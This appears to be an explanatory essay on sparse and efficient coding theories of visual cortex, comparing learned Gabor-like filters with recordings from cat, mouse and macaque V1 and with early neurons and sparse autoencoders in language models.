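The random arrival of photons adds noise with about equal power at every frequency, so a filter that kept growing with f would mostly amplify noise at the finest scales. The best filter therefore rises to a peak and then falls. As the light dims, noise becomes stronger relative to the signal, and the peak moves towards coarser detail and finally disappears. With a few constants fixed for all light levels, the predicted curves agree well with measured human contrast sensitivity from bright light to dim.

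This is a good theory of the retina, but it doesn't produce edge filters. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and Atick expected the cortex to need more complex regularities. Compression is also an odd goal for V1, which has roughly a billion neurons, while the two optic nerves contain about two million fibres. Redundancy therefore probably increases between the optic nerves and V1. For this reason, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew part of the original hypothesis and argued that the brain should make hidden regularities explicit. To learn how often something happens, an animal needs neurons that are active for that thing and for little else. If most neurons respond to most inputs, the counts for different things get mixed together.

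### A penalty on activity

Barlow's revised argument favours a sparse code, in which only a few units are active for any one input. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, had already tested whether such a code would produce edge filters. They treated a patch of image I(x, y) as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ(x, y), each multiplied by an activity aᵢ. Their program minimised

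$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and σᵢ is the typical size of aᵢ. The simplest choice for S is the absolute value. Taking σᵢ as 1, the sum of S is then 6 for two units with activity 3 but only 4.24 for one unit with activity 4.24, although the total squared activity is the same. The penalty favours a single strong response over several moderate ones. Olshausen and Field also tried two other functions for S and got similar results.

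The program alternated between finding the best activities for each patch, with the patterns fixed, and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. It trained on patches 16 pixels square, cut from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Olshausen and Field first filtered the photographs to even out the power at different frequencies, much as the retina does, and to remove the finest detail.

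The 192 patterns started as random noise and settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all became small, oriented and selective for a band of spatial frequencies. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the ratio for simple cells is about 2. Their frequency bands were about 1.1 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in the cells. The program had no labels and no task besides describing each patch using few patterns. The results do not explain complex cells, or why some simple cells respond more strongly to one direction of movement.

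Principal component analysis, which finds the uncorrelated patterns that capture the most variance, doesn't produce edge filters from the same kind of data. Its patterns spread over the whole patch. A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), shows why with a picture of squiggly lines. Olshausen and Field measured the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart and generated a new image with similar pair statistics, but the new image had no lines. The lines came back when they used the statistics of three-by-three blocks instead. Detecting a line requires a relation among at least three points, which pairwise correlations don't capture.

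### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached a similar result with a different goal. They wanted filters whose outputs were statistically independent, so that knowing one output would not help predict another. They used independent component analysis, which can also separate voices in a mixed recording. Their version passes each output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the filters to maximise the information in all the outputs together.

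Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four scenes of trees and leaves. For comparison, they computed two sets of filters that only remove correlations between the filters' outputs. Infinitely many sets can do that, so decorrelation alone does not determine what a filter looks like.

| Method | Typical filter | Kurtosis of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Waves across the whole patch | 3.74 |
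| Symmetric whitening | One-pixel centre with a surround | 4.5 |
| Independent components | Short, oriented edges | 10.04 |

Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and higher for outputs that are usually near zero but occasionally large, so it is a rough measure of sparseness.

Barlow had called edges "suspicious coincidences", and Bell and Sejnowski used Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of sine waves, to explain the coincidence. An edge forms where the phases of waves of many frequencies line up. Pairwise correlations miss this alignment because they record only the strengths of the waves. A photograph looks like noise if its phases are scrambled, though the scene is still recognisable if the waves are made equally strong and their phases are kept.

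Using the S-shaped function amounts to assuming that the independent components are sparse, so both programs were searching for sparse outputs. The agreement between the two experiments is therefore weaker confirmation than it first appears. Image preparation also affected the results. Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters detected very fine detail, but the same algorithm produced patterns at a range of scales when they ran it on Olshausen and Field's filtered images.

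### Where the stripes come from

Symmetry explains the wave in a Gabor filter, though not the bell curve. In a large collection of photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them, and hardly at all on where the pair sits in the frame. To see what follows, take a row of pixels joined into a ring, so that there are no ends. Let C(d) be the covariance of two pixels d steps apart. The principal components are the patterns that the covariance matrix returns unchanged apart from a scaling. Applying the matrix to a wave cos(kx) gives

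$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\big(k(x+d)\big)=\cos(kx)\sum_d C(d)\cos(kd)-\sin(kx)\sum_d C(d)\sin(kd)$$

The last sum is zero because C(d) is the same for a step left as for a step right, while the sine changes sign, so the terms cancel in pairs. This leaves the original wave times a number, which is the amount of variance the wave accounts for. The same is true of every wave that fits around the ring. In two dimensions, the waves become striped gratings. The result is only approximate for real patches, because they have borders.

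This calculation does not involve edges. Olshausen and Field took noise with the same power at each frequency as natural scenes and obtained principal components that looked identical to those of the scenes.

When the training images contain many edges, sparsity gives the filters their bell-curve envelope, because it favors descriptions that use few active units. Describing an edge with full-width gratings takes many units, because many gratings must line up in phase to form it. Describing it pixel by pixel also takes many, because the edge runs through many pixels. Striped patches about as long as a typical stretch of edge can describe it with only a few active units.

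The small filters learned from photographs reflect small structures in the photographs, not sparsity alone. When Olshausen and Field trained their program on artificial images built from a few full-width gratings, it learned full-width gratings. It learned single pixels from images made of scattered pixels, and Gabor patterns from images made of Gabor patterns. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) supports this for supervised training. Fully connected networks trained to classify inputs learned small filters that tiled the image and matched those of a convolutional network. Experiments with artificial scenes traced this to local structure beyond pairwise correlations.

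### A theorem about invariant networks

The argument so far concerns symmetry in the data. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, prove a result about symmetry in the learner, whatever the data look like. If a network's output never changes when certain transformations act on its input, then its weights must be waves, or the equivalent of waves for those transformations. The main assumptions are:

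- The transformations form a finite group, meaning that one can combine and undo them. The shifts of a ring of d pixels are an example.
- The output is exactly invariant to all of them.
- The weights are complex numbers, and they are not all zero.
- The network has what Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries. For shifts, this means that if two sets of weights have the same overall size and give the same output for every input, they differ only by a complex factor u of size 1.

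For the ring, the proof takes a few lines. Shifting the input one way has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. Since the output doesn't change, the shifted weights compute the same function as the original ones, and by the last assumption w(g + 1) = u·w(g) at every position g. After d shifts the weights are back where they started, so u multiplied by itself d times is 1. The only solutions are

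$$w(g)=w(0)\,e^{2\pi i k g/d}$$

for a whole number k. The real and imaginary parts are two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. In the simplest network the theorem covers, the output is |w·x|², the sum of the squares of the two filters' responses. That is the energy model of a complex cell, with filters that run all the way round the ring.

The theorem explains less about trained vision networks than it might seem to. Ordinary networks have real weights, and image classifiers are only roughly invariant to shifts. Marchetti and colleagues extend the result to deep networks, but only if the first layer has complex weights at right angles to one another and the rest of the network meets further technical conditions. They don't know whether it applies to attention. Most importantly, the waves in the theorem never fade out, so it doesn't cover Gabor filters, as Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge.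 They suggest that a theory of symmetries defined only locally might include these filters.

### How exact do the filters have to be?

All these explanations treat each filter as the solution to a problem. In *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022) instead drew filters at random under the constraints that weights should be similar at nearby pixels and shrink with distance from a centre. They fitted one number for each constraint to 8,358 cells in mouse V1, after shifting every receptive field to the same centre. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match to the cells' covariances, random filters with both constraints scored 0.30. Without the second constraint the score was 0.97, and pure noise scored 0.98.

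The mathematics is the same as in the symmetry argument. A covariance that depends only on distance gives sine waves, and adding a centre turns them into wavelets, which are waves that fade out. But Pandey and colleagues put the centre in by hand, so their model describes localisation without explaining it. A matching covariance also can't show that the individual cells are random, because very different populations of cells can have the same covariance.

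Random filters can still be useful. In one task, a network with fixed random filters was trained to detect a 50-hertz tone in noise by adjusting only its output weights. With filters modelled on the strain sensors of insect wings and tuned to a suitable frequency band, 25 neurons reduced the error to 0.5 per cent. With unstructured random filters, the network needed about 300. When the wing-inspired filters were tuned to a band that excluded the tone, even 300 neurons left an error of 16.3 per cent. For this task, the right range of frequencies mattered far more than the exact shape of the filters.

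### The same objective inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder minimises nearly the same quantity as Olshausen and Field's program. In its basic form, it takes a vector x of a language model's internal activity and minimises

$$L=\Big\|x-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. This is Olshausen and Field's objective with the absolute value for S, applied to a network's activity instead of an image patch. Both methods allow more patterns than the input has dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines this case in detail. One small difference is that a sparse autoencoder usually forbids negative activities. Another is that it computes activities in one pass through an encoder, whereas Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best activities for every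 patch. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

The tool therefore favours sparse features wherever researchers apply it. Olshausen and Field's tests with planted patterns are encouraging, because the method recovered very different patterns when the data really did consist of a few parts at a time. But they also found that the activities had a kurtosis of 7 before any training, with random patterns, because the penalty pushes small values towards zero. Training raised it to 20. A feature may thus be rarely active because of the penalty, so rarity alone is poor evidence that the network uses the feature, or that vision and language models work alike if the same tool found the features in both. Better evidence comes from changing a feature and measuring the effect on the model's output, or from checking that the feature persists under a different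 penalty, as Gorton did with the double-curve feature.

### What the explanations predict for text

Text has no counterpart to brightness. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and the tokens are numbered arbitrarily, so token 500 is no more similar to token 501 than to any other. Some tokens are also much more common than others. Even among letters, Atick notes, about one in ten in English is an E and about one in a thousand is a Z.

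Efficient coding predicts that a good system deals with these frequencies first. Barlow called this kind of redundancy manifest, because simple counting reveals it. In most language models, the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, removes some of this redundancy before the text reaches the network. Common words usually get a single token and rare words several, much like the short and long codes in Atick's DNA example. The remaining redundancy is in combinations, such as the H that often follows a T. Efficient coding implies that early layers should exploit these combinations, but it doesn't predict what the detectors will look like.

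Sparse coding gives a more definite prediction. A stream of tokens is already as sparse as possible, with one active symbol at each position. If tokens occurred independently, a sparse code would just reproduce them, as Olshausen and Field's program reproduced single pixels. They do not occur independently, so one unit for a frequent run such as "New York" saves activity compared with two separate units. The runs worth a unit are suspicious coincidences in Barlow's sense. For two tokens i and j, a standard measure is

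$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

where P_ij is the probability that they occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. If each makes up one token in a thousand and the pair occurs once in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, so the pair is a hundred times as common as chance would make it. Dividing by the separate probabilities corrects for the unequal frequencies. Sparse coding thus predicts detectors for common token sequences, and none for most rare ones.

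Symmetry predicts little about most of the vocabulary, since shifting every word one step along would change the statistics. But some groups of words, such as the months, do have an order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them. They worked out what this implies for word embeddings, which are simple models that learn one vector per word purely from which words occur near each other. These models learn the largest components of a matrix that is approximately the logarithm above, computed for every pair of words. Because the calendar wraps around, the calculation for the ring of pixels also applies to months. The components are sine waves in the time of year, and the two largest place the months on a circle.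 Years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry for a pair of months from the co-occurrence statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary, and the months (excluding "May", which is ambiguous) still formed a circle in the right order. The order comes from how often each month occurs with other words. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words were not.

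These waves correspond to principal components rather than Gabor filters. They extend over the whole year, as the gratings extend over the whole patch, because the theory uses only pairwise statistics. Its proofs also cover only word embedding models, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model can adjust its representation to the context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer, so the model's layers produce part of this geometry.

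## How closely do these filters match cells in the visual cortex?

Sparse coding produces filters that look like Gabor functions. Theorists counted this as a success because physiologists already used Gabor functions to describe simple cells. How much the match shows depends on how good that description is. Gabor functions might fit simple cells well but explain little about how most of V1 responds to an ordinary scene.

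### Fitting Gabor functions to cells

Jones and Palmer (1987) carried out the classic test. They had mapped how light at each point in the receptive field affected simple cells in the cat's visual cortex, and they fitted a Gabor function to each map by least squares. If the cells had some regular feature that Gabor functions lack, such as a bend in the stripes, subtracting the fit from the map would leave a visible pattern. They found no spatial pattern in what remained and could not distinguish it statistically from random error.

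A map like this can predict a cell's response to other images only if the cell simply adds up the light across its field. Jones and Palmer tested this against a second set of measurements. *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex* (Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer, 1987) had recorded how 36 simple cells responded to drifting gratings, with orientations and spatial frequencies taken from a 16-by-16 grid. If a cell only adds, spots and gratings should give the same filter, and for most parameters the two estimates agreed closely. Jones and Palmer called the Gabor function a "useful and reasonably accurate description" of most spatial aspects of simple cells.

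Learned filters can be compared with these fits. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* plots the shapes of 25 of the cat cells and 93 monkey cells beside the fields of a trained model. The model's fields were closer to the cells' with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, than with a whitening filter, which evens out the power at different frequencies, so the quality of the match depends partly on which filter the modeller chooses.

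Complex cells respond to light and dark bars alike, and the two cancel in an ordinary average, so researchers use a different method. They collect the images that came just before each spike and look for patterns whose strength varies unusually within that collection. According to a review by Carandini and colleagues (2005), *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, most complex cells in the cat yield two such patterns. Both resemble Gabor functions, with phases about 90 degrees apart, as in the energy model. In one study, the patterns predicted the cells' preferred orientations with an average error of 3.6 degrees. Some monkey cells yielded extra patterns, including ones that suppress firing. When researchers used the patterns to predict responses to natural images, the predictions for most complex cells were far less accurate than the noise in the recordings would have allowed.

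### The other 85 per cent

Olshausen and Field, whose program had learned edge filters in 1996, became prominent critics of the textbook account of V1. In 2005 they estimated that this account leaves as much as 85 per cent of the area's function unexplained. Olshausen sets out the short multiplication behind this figure in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*

The first number is the share of cells that physiologists have studied adequately, which Olshausen estimated at 40 per cent. Experimenters lower an electrode into the cortex and stop when it picks up large, frequent spikes. Olshausen estimated that this method misses 5 to 10 per cent of cells because their spikes are small, another 5 to 10 per cent because they don't respond to the experimenter's stimuli, and 50 to 60 per cent because they rarely fire. The 40 per cent figure allows for overlap between these groups. The average firing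 rate in primate cortex, estimated from the brain's energy supply, is around one spike per second, but many cells in published studies fire faster than that with no stimulus.

The second number is how much of a sampled cell's behaviour the standard models predict when the animal sees natural scenes, which Olshausen put at 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.4\times 0.3=0.12 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.4\times 0.4=0.16$$

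so roughly 85 per cent remains.

This is a rough figure, and it counts every unsampled cell as wholly unexplained. If those cells behave like the ones already studied, the unexplained share falls to between 60 and 70 per cent. This lower estimate is still large, and it has better support. Carandini and colleagues report a study of monkeys watching simulated natural vision, in which a standard model predicted about 40 per cent of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's response that repeats when the stimulus repeats. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, one stage earlier, are much easier to predict. A linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing there and mostly gets only the size wrong, whereas models of V1 miss some bursts entirely and predict others that never happen.

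Olshausen and Field also objected to the stimuli. Bars, spots and gratings are enough to characterise a linear cell, because its response to any image is the sum of its responses to the parts. They may not be enough for a nonlinear cell, and there are too many possible images to test them all. Even an 8×8-pixel patch with 64 grey levels has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. An experimenter who shows only bars will find cells that prefer some bars to others, and the division into simple and complex cells might itself be partly a product of this method.

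### Inception loops

A trained network offers a way around the shortage of experimental time, since it can process millions of images overnight. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used one to search for the images that individual cells in mouse V1 prefer. The procedure takes at least two days:

1. On the first day, the mouse views about 5,000 natural photographs for half a second each while a microscope records from more than 2,000 cells. The method is calcium imaging, in which a cell glows more brightly when it fires.
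2. Overnight, a convolutional network with three shared layers learns to predict each cell's response from the photograph. It also takes account of the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running.
3. A program uses feature visualisation, as Olah's team did with InceptionV1, to create the image with the highest predicted response for one cell. This image is the cell's most exciting input.
4. On a later day, the same mouse sees the synthetic images, and the microscope records from the same cells.

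The last step matters most because networks can respond strangely to images unlike those they were trained on, and we could learn nothing about the mouse from a synthetic image that excites only the model.

Many of the images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, speckled textures and curved strokes, and looked nothing like Gabor functions. For a fair comparison, Walker and colleagues searched a fine grid of parameters for the best Gabor function for each cell in the model, then showed both images to one of the mice. Of 150 cells, 131 responded more strongly to the synthetic image, 93 of them by a statistically significant margin. Only 2 responded significantly more to the Gabor function. This also counts against the energy model, which predicts that the best stimulus for a complex cell is a Gabor function.

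Most cells also responded more strongly to the synthetic images than to natural ones. Walker and colleagues searched 5,000 new photographs for the best patch for each cell, matched in size and contrast to the synthetic image, and 114 of the 150 cells still responded more to the synthetic image. The best patches often looked strikingly similar to the synthetic images, though, which suggests that mice regularly see these patterns outside the laboratory.

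The synthetic image that most excited a cell, when used as a linear filter, predicted the cell's responses less well than its conventional receptive field did, and some of those conventional fields looked like Gabor functions. The same cell can have a Gabor-like field, which is the best linear summary of its responses across many photographs, and still respond most strongly to a corner or checkerboard. The 150 cells were selected because they responded reliably and because both a linear model and the network could predict their responses reasonably well.

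### Cells with two-part receptive fields

The image that drives a cell most strongly doesn't show which changes to that image the cell tolerates. Complex cells, for example, tolerate changes in position. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of tolerance by synthesising 20 images for each cell. They made the images as different from one another as possible while keeping the cell's response to each, in the model, to at least 85 per cent of its response to the best image.

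The method gave the expected results on simulated cells. It produced 20 nearly identical Gabor patches for a simple cell and Gabor patches with different phases for a complex cell. Some mouse cells resembled each type. Many others had a receptive field in two parts, although the synthesis did not require this. One part contained the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other contained what looked like different crops of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

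They then tested the description by building images from it. Two-part images kept the fixed pattern and filled the rest with random pieces of a texture optimised for that cell. Full-texture images filled the whole receptive field with random pieces of an optimised texture, as would suit a cell that tolerates shifts everywhere. The following results come from recordings in mice:

| Image shown to the mouse | Average response |
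|---|---|
| The 20 varied images | 75% of the response to the best image |
| Two-part images | 86% of the response to the varied images |
| Full-texture images | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| Best image with the fixed part blanked out | Reduced to 74% |
| Best image with the varying part blanked out | Reduced to 33% |

The contrast between 86 and 31 per cent is the strongest evidence for the two-part description, because both kinds of image came from the same model and only one worked well in the animal. Both parts contribute to the response, but the textured part contributes more. The response also depends on what each part contains. Putting random photograph patches in the fixed part reduced the response to the two-part images to 55 per cent, and using another cell's texture reduced it to 74 per cent.

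Ding and colleagues mostly tested cells with high tolerance, but they found the same pattern in a random sample of the roughly 79 per cent of cells that were reliable and well predicted. The same analysis of electrode recordings from other mice gave similar measurements, so the two parts are unlikely to be an artefact of the microscope merging neighbouring cells.

The evidence about what the cells are for comes only from the model. Ding and colleagues used 11,788 photographs in which people had outlined each bird, and ran more than a million crops from them through models of 1,200 cells. The crops that excited a model cell most were more likely than random crops to contain part of an outline, and the outline tended to fall along the boundary between the cell's two parts. In about 77 per cent of cells, the varying part responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did.

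Because real photographs differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, Ding and colleagues replaced each bird and each background with a plain grating, keeping the outlines. For 99.1 per cent of the modelled cells, the best crop contained a boundary between two gratings. The gratings differed only in spatial frequency for 39.2 per cent of cells, only in orientation for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. By contrast, most simulated simple cells (83.3 per cent) and complex cells (75 per cent) preferred a single grating with no boundary.

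The figure of 99.1 per cent describes only the one crop, out of a large set, that the model ranks highest for each cell. A cell's top-ranked crop can show a boundary even if the cell also responds well to many other things. No mouse saw these grating images. In the University of Göttingen press release *How mice see* (2026), co-author Alexander Ecker says that the predicted images are "not fantasies of our AI model" and that experiments in mice confirmed the predicted properties. That is fair for the two-part receptive field, but the preference for object boundaries still needs to be tested in mice.

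### Wiring between the cells

Ding and colleagues also examined Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that the cortex builds tolerant cells by combining stricter ones. They used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 cells in one mouse with a reconstruction of their connections from electron microscope images. They had good data on both wiring and responses for 19 sending cells, which formed 706 pairs with the cells they contact. For comparison, they used 18,162 pairs whose fibres run close together without connecting.

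Receiving cells were more tolerant than the cells sending to them, and the difference was slightly larger in connected pairs than in comparison pairs (0.16 against 0.14 on the study's scale). Less tolerant sending cells also made more connections for each millimetre that the two cells' fibres ran side by side. Ding and colleagues describe this as the first evidence of such a hierarchy between individual cells within one layer of one cortical area. The evidence agrees with Hubel and Wiesel's idea, but it is weak. The difference only just reached statistical significance, the sample had only 19 sending cells, and every cell's tolerance was estimated with a model because this mouse had watched films and never saw the synthetic images. In InceptionV1, by contrast, researchers can directly inspect the exact weights that turn Gabor filters into complex Gabors.

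### Did an artificial network predict a kind of brain cell?

Researchers described high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 in 2020 and 2021 without a known brain cell as a model. Finding similar cells in mice would therefore be good evidence for universality. When researchers name an artificial neuron after a famous cell, by contrast, they may be seeing what they expect.

Ding and colleagues write that the two-part cells closely parallel these detectors, and that the arrangement "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision. The parallel is incomplete, however. The detectors in InceptionV1 respond to texture of any orientation, while the mouse cells respond to a particular pattern in one part and a particular texture in the other. About a fifth of the mouse cells responded most strongly to a boundary defined by orientation alone.

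The cells were also found using a convolutional network. If such networks tend to represent texture boundaries, one trained to imitate the cortex might wrongly include them in its model of a cell. The recordings answer much of this objection, because a feature that existed only in the model would not have driven real cells. Ding and colleagues also got similar results for each cell when they repeated the synthesis with a different network architecture, a different method of generating images and a different measure of variety. The objection still applies in part to the boundary preference, because no recordings support it.

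The photographs are another possible common factor, since InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet and the mice also viewed ImageNet pictures. Photographers often put a sharp subject in front of a blurred background, so a model fitted to responses to photographs gets more data on that contrast than on others. This could have affected which of the cells' preferences the model captured best, though it can't have created the cells themselves.

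If the similarity holds up, it suggests that detecting texture boundaries is useful to any system that has to separate objects from backgrounds, but it does not show that the mouse and the network compute them the same way. Schubert and colleagues traced the network's detectors to two groups of inputs, and nobody has yet traced the inputs of a two-part cell in comparable detail.

### Monkeys and the question of which layer is V1

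The textbook account comes from cats and monkeys, and Ding and colleagues say that their findings in mice need testing in other species, including primates. Mice may be a special case. Walker and colleagues suggest that a small animal with limited brain capacity might benefit from extracting complicated features early. When researchers synthesised the images that most strongly excite modelled cells in macaque V1, they mostly got oriented edges and gratings, consistent with Hubel and Wiesel's work.

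However, Gabor filters are an incomplete model of macaque V1 cells. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared two kinds of starting filter in networks that predict macaque V1 responses. It reports much better predictions from filters with complicated shapes than from Gabor filters, especially for cells that earlier tests had found to prefer complicated patterns.

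V1 doesn't correspond closely to the first layer of an image network either. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, the fifth convolutional layer of the network VGG predicted macaque V1 responses better than any other VGG layer, in agreement with an earlier study. A network trained directly on the cells' responses did better still. Layer numbers are a poor basis for comparison, because VGG's filters are only three pixels wide and it needs several layers to cover an area as large as one AlexNet filter. Still, the first layer resembles V1 only in how its filters look, and only in some networks.

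### Networks with a built-in V1

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that the image networks whose internal layers best matched recordings from macaque V1 were also harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to the pixels, calculated to cause a mistake. They therefore built networks called VOneNets, in which a fixed model of V1 replaces the first trained stage. The model contains Gabor filters whose orientations, sizes and spatial frequencies follow the distributions that physiologists have measured. Half of its 512 channels act as simple cells and half as complex cells. The model then adds random noise to imitate the variability of spiking, with more noise for stronger responses. Training adjusts only the layers after this stage.

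VOneNets were more robust to altered images than ordinary networks. The shape of the filters alone can't be the reason, since ordinary networks also learn Gabor filters. One possible reason is the mix of filters. When *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) drew the filters' parameters evenly from their possible ranges instead of from the biological distributions, robustness to corrupted images, such as noisy ones, fell by a relative 8.72 per cent.

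The noise may also explain the robustness. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) separated the fixed filters from the noise and tried simpler versions of each. Wavelets protected better against adversarial attacks than the filters modelled on monkeys, which casts doubt on whether this kind of robustness requires a faithful copy of V1. However, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) reports a further gain from also simulating the stages before the cortex, and its version for small images left out the noise. The two papers partly measure different kinds of robustness, since networks that resist deliberate attacks often do no better on ordinary corruption, and networks that handle corruption well often do no better against attacks.

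### Feedback, neighbours and context

While InceptionV1 classifies an image, the output of a first-layer neuron depends only on the pixels in its own patch. The neuron receives no feedback from later layers and always gives the same output for the same patch. A V1 cell's response also depends on the surrounding image and on feedback from later visual areas, and it varies when the same image is shown again.

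Olshausen cites anatomical work in which less than 5 per cent of the excitatory connections to V1's main input layer came from the lateral geniculate body. Most of the rest come from other cells in the cortex. A few connections can have a strong effect, but a separate physiological study attributed less than 35 per cent of a V1 cell's response to geniculate input. Another found that the ongoing activity of the surrounding cells could account for 80 per cent of the variance in a single cell's responses.

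This input makes cells sensitive to context. In an experiment on 122 cells, surrounding a line with a texture of other lines reduced the response by 34 per cent on average, although the texture lay outside the receptive field, the area where a stimulus can normally drive the cell. When experimenters showed V1 cells a film of natural scenes that extended to four times the diameter of the receptive field, each spike carried 1.85 times as much information on average as when the film covered only the receptive field. The surroundings suppressed some responses and strengthened others, which made the cells more selective.

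The receptive field measured for a V1 cell also depends on the stimuli used. Carandini and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers estimated the same cells' receptive fields from rapid sequences of gratings, rapid sequences of photographs, and natural-looking films. Each estimate best predicted responses to the kind of stimulus it came from. The patterns that excite a cell stayed fairly stable across stimuli, but the patterns that inhibit it changed in complicated ways. A Gabor fit to a V1 cell therefore holds for the conditions under which it was measured, whereas an artificial filter applies the same weights to every image.

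## What do early neurons in a language model detect, and do they recur across models?

If the early layers of a language model do the job that edge filters do in vision, they should detect simple, common patterns in text. Sparse coding predicts that these patterns are frequent runs of tokens. Elhage and colleagues found early neurons that fit this description in models of 16 to 64 layers. One responds to the token "ing" when it follows "Trend", completing the word "Trending". Many others respond to compound words or words of several tokens. They called this mapping of the tokeniser's artificial pieces back onto meaningful units "de-tokenization".

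Early neurons also distinguish between uses of the same token. One responds to the word "die" in German text, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of the three responds to it in English. Others respond to the character "<" only in Python code, only in chat logs or only in web markup. Because the token "die" is identical in all four languages, a neuron for the German word depends on information about the surrounding text, which attention heads must first bring in. Some early neurons therefore depend on more than a short local pattern, unlike edge filters.

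These examples come from models in which Elhage and colleagues had replaced the standard nonlinear function with one that lets strong activations suppress weak ones, which encourages the model to represent each feature with a single neuron. They had made almost no progress in understanding early neurons in ordinary models. They chose the examples informally, mostly by looking at text that strongly activated each neuron, and later warned that such text reveals little about what a neuron does when it is weakly active. The detectors also vary with model size. A small model might have one neuron for any token that looks English but is German in context, where a larger model has a separate neuron for the German "die".

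### Dead neurons and token detectors

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for similar detectors in ordinary models from the OPT family, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OPT neurons use the rectifier, so each one is either exactly zero or active, and the researchers recorded only whether each neuron was active.

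In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were never active across 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, forum posts, mathematics, legal text and code. These "dead" neurons are confined to the first half of the network, and the live neurons beside them are rarely active. Some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test data. Either way, early neurons in these models are far more selective than early vision neurons such as InceptionV1's curve detectors.

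Voita and colleagues searched the live neurons for token detectors, which respond to a particular token regardless of what comes before it. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95 per cent of the time when one of a group of at most five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activity. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. The tokens in a group are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

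In the largest model, each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover more than 10,000. Most of the tokens detected in each layer have no detector in any earlier layer. The same holds for sequences of two and three tokens.

The residual stream makes this division possible, because a detector in the tenth layer can read the token's identity from it without relying on detectors in the fifth. The token detectors in successive OPT layers mostly work independently, whereas each layer of curve detectors in InceptionV1 builds on the one before.

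The embedding already identifies the token, but Voita and colleagues found a possible reason for token detectors in what they add to the residual stream. The "weather" neuron raises the scores of likely next tokens, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80 per cent of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. The stream has to end as a prediction of the next token, so part of the model's processing is removing information it no longer needs, which edge filters don't have to do.

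Unlike the rest of the OPT family, the model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons, and its early neurons are not selective for a few tokens. It also rescales activity after each attention and MLP step, while the other models do so before. Voita and colleagues suspect that this difference is the cause. If they are right, whether a language model has easily recognisable token detectors can depend on a small design choice.

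### Neurons that track position

Some OPT neurons respond to where a token is in the text and ignore which token it is. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a neuron's activity and position, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other:

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here T is the length of the text (2,048 tokens), f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. If position makes no difference, f_p equals f everywhere, so every logarithm is zero and I is zero. A neuron that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second has f = 1/2, so each position contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues counted any neuron with I above 0.05 as positional.

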